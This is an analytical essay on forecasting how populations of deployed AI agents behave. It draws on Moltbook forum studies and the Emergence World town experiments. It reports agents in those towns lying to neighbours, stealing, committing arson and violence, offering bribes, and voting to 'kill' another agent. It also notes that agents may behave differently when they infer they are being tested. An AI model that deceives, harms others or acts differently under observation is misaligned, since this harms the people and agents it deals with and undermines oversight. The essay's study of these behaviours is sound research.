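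Li and Tao write about simulations of people. Their other main objection, that an agent can sound like a voter without deciding like one, hardly applies when the target is AI agents without personas. Their point about the environment still applies in full, because the operator of a real marketplace decides which offers an agent sees and how quickly it may respond. A forecast that gets those rules wrong can fail even if it uses exactly the right model.

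### The six principles with AI agents as the target

The PIMMUR audit assesses claims about people and exempts studies that only test whether a group of machines behaves in a certain way. A forecast about deployed agents must also hold outside the simulation, so some of the audit's requirements should still apply. The reassessment below extends the audit and is not one of its findings.

**Minimal control** still matters for forecasts about AI agents, but it needs a different test. The auditors count a sentence as steering if the simulation would run without it but the reported effect would probably disappear. For AI agents, the better test is whether an owner would plausibly write the sentence. A business might well tell a pricing agent to avoid anything that undermines profitability, as Fish and colleagues did in the prompt that led to the highest prices, but no business would tell a purchasing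 agent to show confirmation bias. The profitability instruction is therefore appropriate in a forecast about agents, even though it might disqualify a study of human sellers.

A lack of interaction between agents is usually still a flaw, whatever the simulation is meant to forecast, because one agent reading that "ten others chose A" is not a society. The exception is an agent whose real job involves reading such totals, such as star ratings or download counts. Simulated agents should also have the same kind of memory as the product they represent. Leaving memory out misrepresents agents that keep notes on past dealings, but so does giving a human-like diary to agents that start every task afresh.

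Uniform behaviour, a fault under **profile**, can be realistic when the forecast is about AI agents. Models usually vary less than people, and assigning them diverse personas does not guarantee diverse behaviour, as Wu and colleagues point out. Deployed agents may be similarly uniform. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that nearly all of the 30 widely used agent products it covers rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. If deployment is that concentrated, a forecast should include the narrow range of behaviour.

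However, three model families still provide more variety than one model, and each owner adds instructions and tools. Ten copies of one agent realistically represent a single firm's fleet, but probably not an open marketplace. The audit's coding is little help here, because a study could meet the requirement by giving ten personalities to a single model. For forecasts about agents, the variety that matters is in the models and scaffolds, and invented personalities usually make a simulation less realistic.

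When a simulation is meant to forecast AI agents, **unawareness** has to be split into whether the agents recognise the theory being tested and whether they recognise that they are being tested. The dispute over an experiment by Flint Ashery and colleagues is about recognising the theory. Pairs of agents earned a reward for choosing the same name, and a whole population came to share one. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that models recognise this as a coordination game from their training data, so the agents may have been reproducing a known result.

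Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, point out that every model they asked described the game as having a single opponent. The best strategy for two players is to keep the first name that works, but if every agent did so, different pairs would settle on different names and the population would stay divided. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned an established name for another without outside intervention, which is hard to explain as recall of a textbook result.

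This dispute matters much less for forecasts about agents. Developers train deployed agents on the same textbooks, so a pricing agent that recognises a standard two-seller problem in a simulation will probably recognise it in deployment. The remaining problem is test recognition, because an agent that infers it is in an experiment may behave differently from one that believes its actions are real.

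To judge whether a simulation is realistic, researchers should compare it with logs of what deployed agents did, such as the prices they set or the messages they sent, rather than with human data. Few simulations can be tested this way today because firms keep most of these logs private.

### Deployed agents have prompts too

Defenders of simulation can reply that prompts steer deployed agents too. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) gives an example from a randomised trial of an agent that helped participants reflect on their careers. The trial team's first prompt limited the agent to a single question per message, required fifteen or more answers from the participant in each session and discouraged heavy praise. Participants found it repetitive, so for the next study the team kept the model but recast the agent as a "conversation partner" with looser rules.

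The reply is correct that sensitivity to prompts is a property of the product. If changing a persona's format can cut GPT-5.2's cooperation from 98% to 23%, two firms that format the same instructions differently may get agents that behave very differently.

But owners write different prompts from researchers because they have different goals. The trial team wanted less repetitive conversations, while a shop will write for sales and a bank for compliance, and both will revise their prompts when customers complain. A researcher's prompt is therefore one of many, most of them unseen, and may not be typical. An average over several prompts may not be typical either if one researcher wrote them all.

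Researchers could make a better forecast by running the simulation with each of several prompts that owners have written for real jobs and reporting the range of results. The finding that agents follow the majority would probably hold across these prompts, because the shape of the curve changed little across models and wordings, but a forecast of 98% cooperation probably would not. Where owners keep their prompts secret, researchers could instead watch agents that the owners have already set up and released.

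## The case for observing live agent populations

Researchers who study agents already in use don't have to guess what the agents' owners put in the prompts. Some researchers therefore regard live populations as the best evidence about agent societies. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MoltNet* that a large live community reveals social behaviour that small experiments cannot. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) add in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* that most earlier studies had fewer than 50 agents, in closed settings.

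Direct measurement eliminates the version, scaffold and world errors defined in the argument from shared nature, but only if the forecast is about the same agents in the same place. Forecasting for another platform or another year reintroduces these errors.

### Agent societies as a subject of their own

Bülbül (2026), in *From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents*, proposes a field that would study the relations AI agents form with one another rather than AI's effects on human society. Its central concept is the "artificial social fact", adapted from the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who was interested in collective patterns, such as languages and customs, that no individual created but that constrain everyone. An artificial social fact is a pattern that arises from repeated interaction among agents, cannot be explained by any single agent's behaviour, and then shapes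 what other agents do. The main example is the experiment by Flint Ashery and colleagues in which a population of agents came to use the same name for something. Because that experiment was a laboratory simulation, one can accept the new field and still doubt that live populations are the best place to pursue it.

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) also want to study agent societies for their own sake. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, they set out four properties a population must have to count as a society.

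| Property | What it requires | A system that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual objectives | Each agent pursues its own or its user's interests, even against the others' | A planner, a coder and a reviewer building one program |
| Rules and governance | A shared system limits what agents may do and see, and settles disputes | Agents that meet across the open internet with no common protocol |
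| Autonomy | The agents make the decisions themselves | Trading programs that carry out fixed strategies |
| Scale and complexity | Many agents interact over a long period | Two or three agents negotiating a price |

The agents' objectives can be identical, as with traders who all want profit, as long as each agent pursues its own when they conflict. The second property excludes some populations that a forecaster would care about. Agents that meet on the open web without common rules are not a society by this definition, but they are still a deployed agent ecosystem and could do damage.

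Lee and colleagues find that no existing system has all four properties. The characters in Smallville acted autonomously, but they shared cooperative goals and numbered only 25. Agents in simulated markets have competing objectives, but they are usually few and have little freedom to act. Moltbook, the public forum for AI agents, is clearly strong only on scale, because observers cannot tell from its posts what owners want from their agents or how closely they steer them. Lee and colleagues respond by calling for testbeds in which researchers can vary each property, and do not argue for relying on live observation instead.

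### How agents joined Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026. It is modelled on Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic-based communities, but only AI agents are supposed to take part. The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that stays active on the owner's computer and can use messaging apps and other tools.

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) describes how an agent joined Moltbook. The agent installed a "skill", a text file with instructions to add Moltbook to its heartbeat, a scheduler that wakes the agent at intervals to work through a checklist. It registered with a single request to the site, and its owner confirmed the registration by email and with a post on X. The agent then regularly downloaded the latest checklist from Moltbook's server, looked through the feed and sometimes commented or posted. Owners could describe a personality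 in a separate file, so an agent's instructions came partly from its owner and partly from the platform.

The size of the population depends on what one counts. Moltbook reported more than 2.6 million registered agents by 12 February. But *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (Li, Han and Zhang, 2026) analysed an archive that recorded only 175,021 agents up to 30 March, with about 2.4 million posts. The security firm Wiz found the site's database open to anyone, and the records showed that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents then registered.

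The forum went offline for a few days at the start of February because of that discovery. On 9 February, agents published 356,389 posts that "minted" units of a Moltbook token, 96% of the day's total. The number of daily active agents peaked at 33,790 on 11 February and then declined. By 9 March, 92.7% of the agents that had acted at least five times had been silent for more than two days, although this measure also counts an agent that visits once a week as gone. The datasets in the studies discussed here end between 31 January and 30 March, so they cover only the forum's first two months.

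### Depth, reciprocity, adaptation and norms

In a thread, a comment on the original post has depth 1, and a reply to that comment has depth 2. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found a mean depth of 1.07 in the first three and a half days, when 93.5% of comments received no reply. Over 40 days, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 85.6% of threads with comments never went beyond depth 1, and that the original poster never commented in 91.4% of these threads. They probably overstate somewhat how shallow the threads are, since their crawler missed some nested comments and they collected full threads for only 7,243 busy posts. By comparison, the median Reddit thread has three levels, according to earlier research cited in *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026).

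Reciprocity measures how often attention is returned. If $E$ is the set of ordered pairs $(i,j)$ in which agent $i$ has commented on something by agent $j$, then

$$r = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (i,j) \text{ in } E \text{ for which } (j,i) \text{ is also in } E}{\text{number of pairs in } E}$$

Holtz measured reciprocity of 19.7% in Moltbook's first days. Later datasets give much lower figures. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found 1.1% over two weeks, Feng and colleagues found 2.9% over a month, and Zerhoudi and colleagues, who cite 22% to 60% for human platforms, found 3.3% over 40 days. The 1.1% is probably too low, because Li had complete threads for only 11.6% of all comments, and a pair counts as mutual only if the sample includes both directions.

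A few very busy accounts also lower reciprocity. One account had left more than 160,000 comments by 8 February, and each agent that never answered its comments added a one-way pair. The reciprocity figure therefore describes the forum as a whole better than it describes a typical agent.

To find out whether agents adapt to one another, Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, converted posts into vectors that represent their meaning. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive groups of ten and picked out the top and bottom 30% of each group by votes. They then calculated whether the next ten posts moved towards the successful ones and away from the unsuccessful ones:

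$$\text{net progress} = \big[d(\text{next}, \text{bottom}) - d(\text{now}, \text{bottom})\big] - \big[d(\text{next}, \text{top}) - d(\text{now}, \text{top})\big]$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the average meanings of two sets of posts. Net progress centred on zero and looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. A second test compared an agent's 20 posts before and after it commented on another agent's post. The later posts were no closer in meaning to the post it had commented on than expected by chance.

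Feng and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they found that agents, especially popular ones, posted more after their most upvoted post than before it. The two findings are compatible, since votes could change how much an agent posts without changing what it posts about. But an agent's most upvoted post may just have come early, when there was less competition for attention. The share of posts that drew any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% after 5 February, so early posts had an advantage unrelated to how agents respond to reward.

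The evidence on norms is also mixed. Feng and colleagues used the token posts as a natural test, because each contained a fixed code that software could detect. In 160 communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, they found 886 posts that discussed the tokens. A language model classified 305 of these as complaints, such as "my feed is 90% JSON blobs" (JSON is the format of the code). Some complaints came from communities that the tokens had never reached.

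Zerhoudi and colleagues, however, saw no evidence that agents enforce norms. Posts received 0.6% as many downvotes as upvotes, whereas downvotes make up 10–20% of all votes on Reddit. The ten accounts with the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. Agents on Moltbook sometimes objected to bad behaviour but almost never used downvotes, the only sanction available to them. The complaints were also rare relative to the nearly 600,000 token posts in the same month's data.

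### What simulated towns had led people to expect

In Smallville, news of a party spread through conversation and five guests turned up. Nothing similar appears in the Moltbook data. Li, Li and Zhou published 45 posts there asking agents to name influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received any comments. Only one received valid recommendations, and those were inconsistent with each other.

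Personas also seem to matter less on Moltbook than in simulations. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their public profile. When Li, Han and Zhang tried to predict which communities an agent would join next, adding its profile did not improve the predictions. Recommending the most popular communities worked better than some methods that try to learn each user's tastes. However, the files in which owners describe an agent's personality are separate from its public profile and stay on the owners' machines, so an agent may follow its instructions closely and still ignore its profile.

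Park and colleagues noticed that their Smallville villagers were too agreeable, and this did carry over to Moltbook, where agents rarely quarrel. Brach and colleagues' emotion classifier labelled anger as the main emotion in only 63 of about 230,000 posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues classed 0.01% of replies as disagreement, but their model was trained on human debates and may miss how agents disagree. The forum was still not safe, since Zerhoudi and colleagues also labelled 7.2% of posts and comments malicious, a category that includes scams.

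*Form Without Function* contrasts Moltbook with simulated towns. It explains that researchers design simulations to bring out social behaviour by giving agents goals, memories and a social setting. Agents on Moltbook have no lasting memory between sessions, no real goals and only a minimal loop of instructions, and they do little beyond following the checklist.

Researchers can test the part about instructions because the platform changed them several times. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of the instruction files and found six changes over 40 days.

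| Date | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Visits every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Share of posts with any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | Caps on an agent's first 24 hours | First-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0 |
| 14 February | Ban on crypto promotion in the main community | Crypto posts there fell by 83% |
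| 25 February | Maths puzzle before a post becomes visible, and looser rules on following others | Posts rose by 160%, and the spam rate nearly doubled |
| About 1 March | New checklist, with replies to comments on one's own posts as first priority | Posts fell by 48% |

The last change is the best test of the explanation. If authors ignored their own threads only because checking them wasn't on the checklist, making it the first priority should have brought them back. But the share of threads in which the author took part fell from 13.1% to 12.7%. The share of comments with upvotes, which the new checklist also encouraged, rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%. Zerhoudi and colleagues had just four days of data after the change and suggest that it needed more time. That is possible, although agents downloaded the checklist every half hour and the number of posts fell within the same four days.

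The table gives less clear support than Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest for their conclusion that hard constraints work and soft guidance does not. They attribute the halving of posts in March to soft guidance, a line telling agents not to post "just because it's been a while". That line may not have caused the fall. Posts had jumped from about 12,000 to 32,000 a day in the last week of February, so part of the drop to about 18,000 may be the end of a surge. The six comparisons also have no control group, and the platform was changing fast for other reasons.

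Nobody varied memory or goals, the other two parts of the explanation. It is also unclear whether Moltbook's agents lacked memory. Li, Li and Zhou list memory as a feature that Moltbook's agents had and Smallville's lacked, which is odd because Smallville's scaffold was built around a memory stream. Li, Han and Zhang say that memory files are optional and usually don't hold an agent's full browsing history. Some agents probably remembered past exchanges and others didn't, but public posts don't show which.

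Goals seem to affect how agents behave. Agents that hardly talked to each other produced hundreds of thousands of token posts in a day once there was something to gain, or once their owners believed there was. Li, Li and Zhou interpret this as a sign that large-scale coordination appears quickly when actions are tied to incentives, but the posts could equally have come from owners who all ran similar scripts.

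The explanation accounts for some of what agents did, such as how often they posted, but not yet for why they didn't converse. A simulation could help: researchers could build a copy of the forum, give half the agents a memory like Smallville's, and see whether their threads get deeper.

### Separating agents from their owners

The agents' most famous behaviour may not have been theirs. In the first days, agents on Moltbook appeared to found a religion called Crustafarianism and publish manifestos against humanity. *The Moltbook Illusion* set out to determine how much of this came from humans. Li reasoned that an agent left to itself posts at regular intervals because its heartbeat wakes it on a schedule, while an owner who tells it to post breaks the rhythm. The measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their mean:

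$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

Li classified agents scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% were in between. Li also traced six viral themes to the first agent that posted about each. None of these agents was a clearly regular poster, and the first to post about Crustafarianism was irregular.

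Other evidence points to human involvement. The news site 404 Media found that the exposed database let people post as any agent. Brach and colleagues cite a finding that activity peaked during North American and European business hours. This suggests people were prompting the agents, though it could also mean owners switch their computers off at night.

Li's percentages are much less reliable than the general point, because software can also act at irregular intervals. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents that were still posting near the end of their study. Their measure classed 99 as irregular, yet the typical gap between actions was under four minutes and often under one. One account acted 58,995 times with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Zerhoudi and colleagues interpret the same kind of irregularity as a sign of automation, since software often works in bursts.

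Moltbook's own change of schedule could also mislead the test. Take an agent that posts at every visit, for five days at four-hour intervals and then, after the change on 5 February, for five days at half-hour intervals. It has 30 gaps of 4 hours and 240 gaps of 0.5 hours, with a mean of 0.89 hours and a standard deviation of 1.10. Its CoV is therefore 1.24, and Li's rule would call it human-influenced although no human intervened. (This example is a check on the method and does not come from any of the studies.)

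Li had no posts of known origin and relied on the forum's shutdown to validate the method. When the forum came back, owners had to log their agents in again, and 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours were irregular. The paper says that human-influenced agents returned first because their owners were paying attention, but this contradicts its other claim that scheduled agents resumed first because they needed no attention.

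The dates are doubtful too. Li says the shutdown lasted 44 hours but gives start and end times about 68 hours apart. A 44-hour shutdown would have ended on 2 February, when Li, Li and Zhou recorded 19,753 active agents. If the forum reopened that day, the agents Li treats as the first to return may not have been the first.

Several other studies assume that no humans were involved. Li, Li and Zhou state that there are no human users in the interaction loop, and Li, Han and Zhang describe agents interacting "without human intervention". If many owners told their agents what to post, the finding that agents ignore feedback may partly reflect owners who had already decided what to say. It is safer to read these results as findings about agents together with their owners. Many forecasts should treat the two together anyway, because deployed agents will have owners who interfere.

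### Objections to relying on live populations

Although a population has to exist before anyone can watch it, observation can still inform forecasts because small or low-stakes populations come before large ones. Brach and colleagues found that within 12 days of the launch, agents had posted passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet recovery phrases on public pages. None of the credentials that Zerhoudi and colleagues could check was still valid by then, but a company planning to let its agents post in public could learn from the incident before its own launch.

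Moltbook also shows how quickly such a forecast can fail. In Holtz's data from the first days, 94.6% of posts received a comment, compared with 40.4% over the full 40 days. Reciprocity fell from about 20% to about 3%. A prediction of the next month based on the first half-week would have been badly wrong, so researchers who observe a live population still need to ask what will change.

Critics can also object that observation doesn't isolate causes, as the dispute over the checklist illustrates, but comparison groups help. Brach and colleagues trained a model on Moltbook posts, and its score on a truthfulness test fell from 36.6% to 18.7%. Training on the same amount of Reddit text lowered the score to 21.4%, so most of the drop had little to do with agents. Moltbook's operators could go further by sending a new checklist to a random half of the agents. Doing so in March would have settled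 whether that month's instructions brought authors back to their threads. Outside researchers can't do that, but they can run small experiments on a live forum, as the 45 test posts show.

The last difficulty is that prompts and owners are hidden. Researchers can't tell which model most Moltbook agents run on, since only 1.5% name one in their profiles. They also disagree about how many agents each owner runs. The Wiz figures imply about 88 agents per human account. Zerhoudi and colleagues, however, found 106,916 linked X accounts, nearly all with a single agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. According to Li, one operator ran four accounts that wrote 32% of the comments in an early sample.

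A platform can predict next week's volume of spam by extrapolating from past totals, without knowing who is behind it, as long as the mix of agents stays the same. To predict what will happen when the models or the rules change, it needs to know what produced the agents' behaviour. Researchers could recruit owners willing to share their agents' instructions, memory files and logs, and compare what the agents were told with what they did. The volunteers might not be typical, but their files would give researchers real prompts to use in simulations.

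## Whether behaviour follows the model or the population around it

Even with real prompts, a researcher forecasting a marketplace has to decide which models to include in the simulation. The easy method is to run each model in a society of its own and average the results, weighted by market share. This works only if an agent behaves much the same whatever other agents surround it. Lee's pricing markets give a reason to doubt that, because the mixed markets were far more competitive than the average of the single-model ones. In Emergence World, Akkil and colleagues ran the same four models separately and together, which allows a closer check.

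### Five towns under the same laws

Each agent in these towns had an energy level that fell constantly, and the agent died if it reached zero. Recharging cost credits. Agents started with three and could earn more by pitching their achievements to the other residents, who voted on which agents deserved grants. They could also beg for credits or steal them. The scaffold gave agents more than 120 tools, including tools for blogging, voting and arson.

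In a company post in May 2026, Akkil and colleagues published the crime totals in the table below. The other columns come from their longer paper.

| Town | Alive at the end, of 10 | Crimes | Votes | Confirmed lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 332, on 58 proposals | 18 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | A moderate number | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | The most of any town | 12 |
| Grok | 0 | 183 | Few proposals | 4 |
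| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | None | 0 |

Law-abiding towns did not necessarily survive. The GPT-5-mini agents broke almost no rules, but they neglected to keep themselves alive and all died within seven days. The Gemini agents all survived, although crime was high and still rising when the run ended.

In the Claude town, 98% of votes were in favour, which Akkil and colleagues call a rubber stamp. The voting rules may have inflated that figure. A proposal needed support from seven of the ten agents, and its proposer counted automatically, so it passed once six others had voted for it. Late opponents may have found the vote closed. The town averaged just under six votes per proposal, which fits this explanation. But very few agents cast early votes against proposals, although their instructions told them not to vote for everything.

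The Claude town's lead in lying is also less certain than the totals suggest. Akkil and colleagues had a Gemini model flag possible deception and then checked each flag against the town's records. The checking was clearly necessary, because only 12 of the 28 flags in the mixed town were confirmed. But an agent that sent the same false plea to five neighbours counted five times, and the 29 flags in the Claude town came from about six episodes. Eleven of the 29 belonged to declared experiments in spreading false claims, which the researchers excluded, leaving 18. The gap between the Claude and Gemini towns could therefore be due to a few agents that begged many neighbours.

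The post reports 352 crimes in the mixed town, but the paper reports 237, made up of 158 acts of violence, 24 thefts and 55 arsons. The researchers do not explain the difference. Part of it may come from intimidation, which Akkil and colleagues list under public order in the project's online documentation but leave out of the paper's definition of a crime. Intimidation can't explain all of it, because the paper's table seems to include at least one case. The paper is also inconsistent about an agent called Flora, listing 28 arsons in one place and 56 in another. The paper's total is more useful because it is broken down by agent, but it may be too low.

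### A forecast from the single-model towns

The mixed town had three Gemini agents, three Grok, two GPT-5-mini and two Claude. In the single-model towns, these models broke rules in 5.3%, 4.6%, 0.4% and 0% of their actions. Someone who had seen only those towns might forecast the mixed town's rate by averaging over its ten agents:

$$\frac{3(5.3) + 3(4.6) + 2(0.4) + 2(0)}{10} = 3.05\%$$

The rates that the same models showed in the mixed town were 4.2%, 0.4%, 0.5% and 0.04%, which give

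$$\frac{3(4.2) + 3(0.4) + 2(0.5) + 2(0.04)}{10} = 1.49\%$$

The forecast is about twice the observed rate. Grok accounts for 1.26 of the 1.56 percentage points between them, or 81%, and Gemini for most of the rest. (This calculation and the others in this part use Akkil and colleagues' figures but are not theirs.)

Equal weighting is a simplification, because the two Claude agents took 8,168 actions and the three Grok agents took 2,277. Weighting each model by its actions in the mixed town gives a forecast of about 2.3%, compared with an observed 1.4%, and reduces Grok's share of the gap between forecast and observation to just under two thirds. If the true number of crimes was 352, the observed rate rises to about 2.1%, which removes most of the gap.

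The rates also cover different lengths of time, because seven of the mixed town's agents died before the end and the all-Grok town lasted only four days. Daily figures help with this. The researchers had the Gemini model classify every action in all five towns and published its running totals by date. These totals are too high because the model also counted failed attempts and diary entries about past crimes, but it classified actions the same way in every town.

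The table below compares forecasts with what happened. The forecasts for the three counts multiply each single-model town's total by that model's share of the ten agents.

| Measure | Forecast | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of rule-breaking, averaged over agents | 3.05% | 1.49% |
| Flagged actions, first four dates | 138 | 47 |
| Flagged actions, whole run | 440 | 600 |
| Crimes in the company post, whole run | 260 | 352 |

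In its first four days, the mixed town was much calmer than the forecast, so the short life of the all-Grok town does not explain the whole difference. By the end, however, the mixed town had more flagged actions and more crimes than the forecast. The total can be high despite a low rate per action if agents act more often, and at least one agent did. Kade, a Claude agent, took 4,122 actions in the mixed town and 1,826 in the all-Claude one. An insurer who pays for each theft would have set the premium too low by relying on the forecast.

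Akkil and colleagues report that the towns had diverged within a week and suggest that the first days could predict the final outcome. That seems right for the single-model towns, since the Grok agents were fighting within hours. But for the mixed town, extending the daily average from the first four dates over the whole run would have given about 200 flagged actions, a third of the actual number.

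Survival also differed from the forecast. Every Claude and Gemini agent survived in its single-model town, so five agents in the mixed town should have survived, but only three did. One of those that died was Mira, a Gemini agent who cast the deciding vote for her own removal.

### Why Grok agents behaved better in mixed company

Akkil and colleagues suggest that the law-abiding majority restrained the Grok agents, an effect they call normative suppression. They use "normative drift" for the broader idea that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of those around it. Two simpler explanations also fit the logs they describe.

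One is retaliation. In the all-Grok town, an agent called Blackbox punched one called Anchor, and Anchor punched back within the same minute. An hour later Flora stole from Anchor, who threatened her and demanded double the money back. Suppose that each crime provokes $r$ further crimes on average. A single unprovoked crime then leads to a total of

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

crimes. If $r$ is 0.9 in a town of ten Grok agents, the total is 10. Now suppose that only Grok agents hit back and that they choose their victims at random. In the mixed town, a Grok agent's nine neighbours included only two other Grok agents, so $r$ falls to 0.2 and the total to 1.25. Crime per Grok agent drops eightfold although no agent has become any less willing to start a fight or return a blow. The value of 0.9 is invented, but the example shows how a modest change in the company can produce a large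 change in the rate without any agent adopting a norm.

The other explanation is that the models played different characters in the mixed town. Every town had the same ten characters in the same roles, and some roles called for more conflict than others. For example, Anchor's instructions were to "manufacture productive conflict", including by physical confrontation, and Flora's were to use resources to build loyalty or "destabilize rivals". In the mixed town, both ran on Gemini. The Grok agents there were a scientist, a designer of new capabilities and Blackbox, an intelligence specialist whose instructions included "Take what you can". Blackbox committed nine of the ten Grok crimes. A fair test would compare these three characters with the same three in the all-Grok town, but the published rate for that town averages over all ten.

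Roles cannot fully explain how often agents broke rules. The character Kade, a risk researcher, broke rules in 3.6% of its actions when it ran on Grok among other Grok agents and in 0.07% when it ran on Claude in the mixed town. Anchor broke rules in only 0.6% of its actions in the mixed town, despite its instructions. Rotating the models through the roles would separate the model's influence from the role's, and varying the number of Grok agents from one to ten would test whether retaliation drives the crime rate.

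### Whether Claude agents learned to steal

The change in the Claude agents was far smaller but attracted more attention. In the company post, Akkil and colleagues suggest, based on one episode, that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. Flora had been burning buildings since the fourth day, and by the tenth she had burned the shared library twice and the home of Kade, a Claude agent, twice. Kade then threatened her once and stole from her twice. The other Claude agent, Lovely, committed no crimes.

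Kade may have learned nothing from Flora. No one in the all-Claude town burned down any homes, so its record doesn't show how a Claude agent responds to arson. Kade's lack of violations there could also be due to chance. At its rate in the mixed town, Kade would be expected to commit 1.3 violations in the 1,826 actions it took in the all-Claude town, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in four. The three violations in the mixed town were all part of a single quarrel, which makes them weaker evidence than three separate incidents would be.

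Forecasters need to know whether agents learn bad behaviour from others or are only provoked into it, because the two require different tests. If agents pick up bad norms, a company needs to watch how its agent changes over weeks among badly behaved agents. If they only respond to provocation, a short test in which another agent attacks the company's agent might reveal the same behaviour.

Lying followed a different pattern from crime. Scaling down the single-model totals gives a forecast of 3.6 confirmed lies from the mixed town's two Claude agents and 1.5 from its three Gemini agents. The researchers confirmed none from the Claude agents and ten from the Gemini agents. (The paper also attributes three to Grok agents, which makes 13, but it gives the total as 12, so one of these figures must be wrong.) The counts are small and the lies came in clusters, but a company that used the single-model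 towns to choose the more honest supplier would have chosen the wrong one for this mixed town.

An agent's model predicted some of its behaviour well. Gemini agents had the highest crime rate and Claude agents the lowest in both settings, and Flora and Mira committed 216 of the 237 crimes. The surrounding population seems to have affected how high the rates were, and for lies it also changed the ranking. Averaging results from single-model societies can't capture these effects, even if the results are accurate for each model.

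### How far the town resembles a workplace

Developers today test a model by itself, usually on tasks that take minutes or hours, but customers then run it for weeks among agents from other suppliers. Akkil and colleagues therefore conclude that safety tests should use the mix of agents expected in deployment. One convincing case of agents behaving differently because of the agents around them would be enough to support this, whatever the exact crime figures. The Grok agents are a fair candidate, even if retaliation caused the change.

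In *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, Angelo (2026) connects the results to firms such as ServiceNow, which already sells AI specialists that carry out whole business processes. Emergence AI has a commercial interest in that connection. Verdict notes that the company builds autonomous agents for businesses and used the results to call for guardrails based on formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a system cannot take certain actions.

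Outside doubts about the town's design have come mainly from commentators. The blog alphai.cz (2026) advises treating the results with caution because they depend so much on the tools and economy the developers built. The essayist reamby, in *The World that deleted itself*, objects that people report the outcomes as facts about the models, though they also reflect how the models performed in one particular world.

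The full instructions support these doubts more strongly than the commentators' general remarks do. Each agent had to maintain its "influence" as well as its energy. The prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to restore influence, just before a warning that physical violence was criminal. The description of the arson tool called it an extreme crime, to be used only by a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Akkil and colleagues say they included such tools to create moral dilemmas. Few owners of real agents would write such instructions or supply a tool for arson.

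All the towns had the same tools and instructions, so the town's design cannot by itself explain why Gemini agents committed hundreds of crimes and Claude agents none. That difference comes from the models and, to some extent, from chance. The experiment can't show whether it would persist in another environment. The instructions were contradictory, but a firm may well give an agent similar ones, telling it to win a contract by almost any means and also to obey the law. The experiment suggests that models resolve such conflicts very differently.

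Of these results, lying is probably the most transferable to real agents, because it requires no special tool. A negotiating agent could misstate its owner's budget as easily as these agents misstated their balances. The results on bribery are more reassuring. The Grok agents made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes and offered five bribes, but across all five towns the researchers could confirm only two completed vote trades and no completed bribes. Counting offers alone would therefore have greatly overestimated the corruption.

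The choice of models limits the forecasts further. Akkil and colleagues used cheaper variants, and chose a Grok version that answers without first reasoning step by step. They also tried only one mix of models, and published detailed figures for a single run of it. Ten places and four models allow 286 mixes, even ignoring which character runs on which model, and each run takes 15 days of real time, so researchers can't test them all. Testing the six possible pairs of models would be a sensible start, because it would show which models provoke or restrain each other.

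### How long a forecast stays valid

A mix of models also changes as developers replace them. The ideal test would rerun the same society on the next generation of models, and the second season of Emergence World comes close to this. It began on 29 June with the same characters and roles, according to *Satya Nitta (CEO d'Emergence AI)* (2026), Journal du Net's interview with Emergence AI's chief executive. The original logs begin exactly three months earlier.

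The second season changed too much at once to isolate the effect of newer models. The successors the researchers announced included Claude Opus 4.7 in place of Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro in place of a Flash model, and a reasoning Grok model in place of a non-reasoning one. These are larger or more capable types of model as well as later versions. The second season also added models from Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral, and shocks such as phishing attacks and false information.

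The company published results in September 2026. In *AI模拟实验现失控行为*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, 杨 describes agents that accepted false information from others without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. This supports one forecast from the first season, that agents on current models will sometimes harm each other. But the report gives no crime counts for individual models, so readers cannot tell from it whether Gemini agents still commit the most crimes or Claude agents the fewest.

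The best evidence across model versions is still the pricing experiment by Fish and colleagues, in which overcharging persisted from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. A forecast that a behaviour can occur may therefore hold for years, but an estimate of how often it occurs should be considered out of date once a company replaces the model, unless someone has tested the new one.

A mixed population can change quickly. If four developers each replace their model every six months, at unrelated times, some part of the mix changes every six or seven weeks on average. Some replacements matter more than others. In the mixed town, replacing the two GPT-5-mini agents would have directly removed only five of the 237 crimes, while a better-behaved Gemini model might have prevented most of them, including Kade's thefts. A forecaster could therefore keep a forecast until the model that contributes most to the total is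 replaced, while watching for signs that a new model has disrupted the others' behaviour.

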